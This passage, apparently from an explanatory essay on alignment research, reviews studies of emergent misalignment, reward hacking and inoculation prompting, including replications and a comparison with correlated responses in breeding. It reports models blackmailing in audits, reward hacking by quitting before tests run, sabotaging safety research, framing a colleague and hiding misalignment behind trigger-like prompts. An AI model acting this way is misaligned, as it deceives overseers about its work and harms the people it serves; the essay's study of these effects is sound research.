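| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
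| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same test score but did not do equally well on the audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct on the audit, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. "A misconduct rate of 1%" therefore doesn't specify a single intervention, and consistency fails for the same reason as it does with "more aligned".

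Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why conduct is good works better than showing it good conduct. Two comparisons support this conclusion. The AI always behaved well in both 30-million-token datasets, but training on the one with more ethical reasoning reduced misconduct much further. The advice dataset also depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misconduct on the test was 19%. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in ways other than adding reasons, and both comparisons use the test score rather than the audit.

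In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though this material didn't resemble the test at all. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and audit, and the experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models. The company's released models show the same pattern, but less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. However, the two models also differ in many other ways.

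### When one behaviour changes others

Training can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the AI wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

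*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control groups in that experiment. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests and behaved well, so training on code wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and these models didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, the insecure code alone couldn't have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it explained the code without implying that the AI had bad intentions.

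The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained models on coding tasks that the company had used in its own training, and the models learned to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a program can quit before the tests run, so none of them fail. The models that learned this also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

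The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but they showed 75 to 90% less misalignment when tested without the instruction. Ordinary safety training in chats afterwards removed the misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

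In both studies, the side effects depended on both the unwanted behaviour and how it was framed. Hacking without the instruction did lead to misalignment, so the effect of reframing doesn't show that hacking was harmless. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from its original training text to associate hacking with bad character, and that the instruction interrupted this association.

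### A confounder in the control

Reframing a request changes its apparent intention, but it also makes the training prompts look different from the test prompts. A model may then learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with irrelevant instructions, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". In their insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant instruction considerably reduced emergent misalignment. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed phrase, removed its benefit. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

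Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment by making the test prompts resemble the training prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the "legitimate purpose" data behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code gave almost none. But the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the original control can't have worked in that model mainly by hiding misalignment. The requests in the "legitimate purpose" data also varied in wording, which makes it harder for a model to rely on one phrase.

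Mixing in harmless data can hide the problem more completely. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, at most 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as code, 25% of its answers were misaligned.

### Do the results replicate?

The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's study using openly available models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that the models reliably learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. One version of a small model, Olmo-7B, framed a colleague in 65% of trials but did little wrong on the other tests. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit. But the researchers tested each prompt on only one model, in a single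 training run, and a prompt can't show much benefit if hacking causes little misalignment without it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model five times under each condition on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose when the model learned to hack and stayed low in runs where it never did. With inoculation prompts, models that hacked almost all the time were about as well behaved as models that hadn't learned to hack.

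Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same framing before the model learned to hack, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults in training. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, though, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A developer who measured only the model's stated opinion would have thought the documents had worked.

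This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with documents, but the two studies used documents for different purposes. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't necessarily protect a model whose later training rewards hacking. Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association, between hacking and a particular view of ethics, which did spread when the model learned to hack. They suspect it takes far more text to override an association the model already has than to create a new one.

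The contrast between the two kinds of insecure code also did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf trained it on both datasets and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on the ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the code requested for teaching. The original control is therefore good evidence about GPT-4o but not about language models in general.

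Some disagreement may come from measurement. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with 40 examples of good advice. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid cure disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can differ greatly in what they do wrong, and that a single rate can count lost ability as bad behaviour.

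### Why does it spread?

According to one explanation, models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and training on harmful examples makes a bad character more likely to appear everywhere. Nadaf tested this by finding a pattern of internal activity that distinguished reckless from careful speakers before any harmful training. Removing that pattern throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding it to a copy without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have worked by preventing that learning rather than by stopping the behaviour from spreading.

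Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's character changes. They compared the model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training data, both measured before the harmful training. Questions less similar to the training data tended to get less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used activity from before training to predict answers after it.

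The correlation of −0.73 shows that the spread is predictable, but similarity may not cause it. For three of the four datasets, more open-ended questions were closer to the training data, and such questions may also be easier to answer harmfully. Li and colleagues have better causal evidence. They changed the data's format but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, and this reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The two explanations may be compatible, if a question brings out the bad character more strongly when it resembles the examples the model learned that character from.

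### Is this like breeding?

Breeders call such side effects correlated responses. If the genes that make hens lay more eggs also make the eggs smaller, breeding from the best layers will shrink the eggs. The response equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, predicts these changes from genetic covariances.

Training has a similar equation. Let A be the behaviour that training strengthens and B some other behaviour. The gradient of A, written ∇A, lists how much A would change for a small increase in each of the model's weights. If training moves the weights a short distance in that direction, with ε for the size of the step, then approximately:

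Change in B = ε × (∇A · ∇B)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In a model with two weights, if ∇A is (3, 1) and ∇B is (2, 1), the product is 7 and B increases along with A. If ∇B is (1, −3), the product is 0 and B stays the same.

Nadaf measured a product of this kind at the first step of training. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the same code did when it was requested for teaching. But ordinary chat data scored higher than either on a comparable scale, so most of the push had nothing to do with bad intentions.

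Gradient training isn't comparable to breeding because it changes one model instead of selecting from a population. A breeder who repeatedly chose the longest reasoners would also make the population more capable, provided that capability was heritable, because the longest reasoners tend to be more capable. Gradient training on length raises capability only if the updates that lengthen a model's reasoning also make it more capable. The correlation of 0.8 between length and capability across finished models doesn't show whether they do. Gradient training also doesn't need existing variation, so it can produce a model with longer reasoning than any before it.

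Some AI development resembles breeding. A company might train 100 versions of a model, keep the best and start the next round from it, and that version passes on its other traits too. Reinforcement learning is only partly similar, because it selects among a model's attempts rather than among whole models. It also can't reward a hack that the model never tries.

Breeding also has no counterpart to inoculation prompting. Hens pass on the same genes whatever the farmer's reason for choosing them, but a sentence in the training prompt can change which other behaviours a model acquires along with hacking. A developer therefore can't use a single measurement of a table like G to predict the side effects of all later training.
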